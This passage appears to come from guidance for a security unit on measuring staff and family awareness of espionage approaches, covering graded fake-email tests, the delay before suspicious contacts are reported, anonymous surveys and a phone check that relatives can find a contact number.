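To compare results over time, the unit should use fake emails of similar difficulty. Rozema and Davis rated difficulty with a NIST scale based on how many visible flaws an email has and how well it fits the recipient's work. The scale predicted behaviour reasonably well, as 7% of people clicked on easy fakes and 15% on hard ones.

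The total number of real reports is harder to interpret. A rise may mean that more spies are writing to the unit or that more people trust the security officer. It helps to record how long each contact had lasted before it was reported. If the typical delay falls from two months to a week, people are probably coming forward earlier, however many approaches there are. The delay figure leaves out everyone who never reports, so the unit should occasionally use an anonymous survey to find out whether people have kept a suspicious contact to themselves, and why.

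Families need a simpler test, which a welfare officer can run by phone before a deployment. The officer can call 20 relatives who have agreed to take part, ask whom they would contact about a suspicious message, and give them a minute to find the number. If only eight can find it, the unit should make the number easier to find before it gives families more training in spotting fakes.
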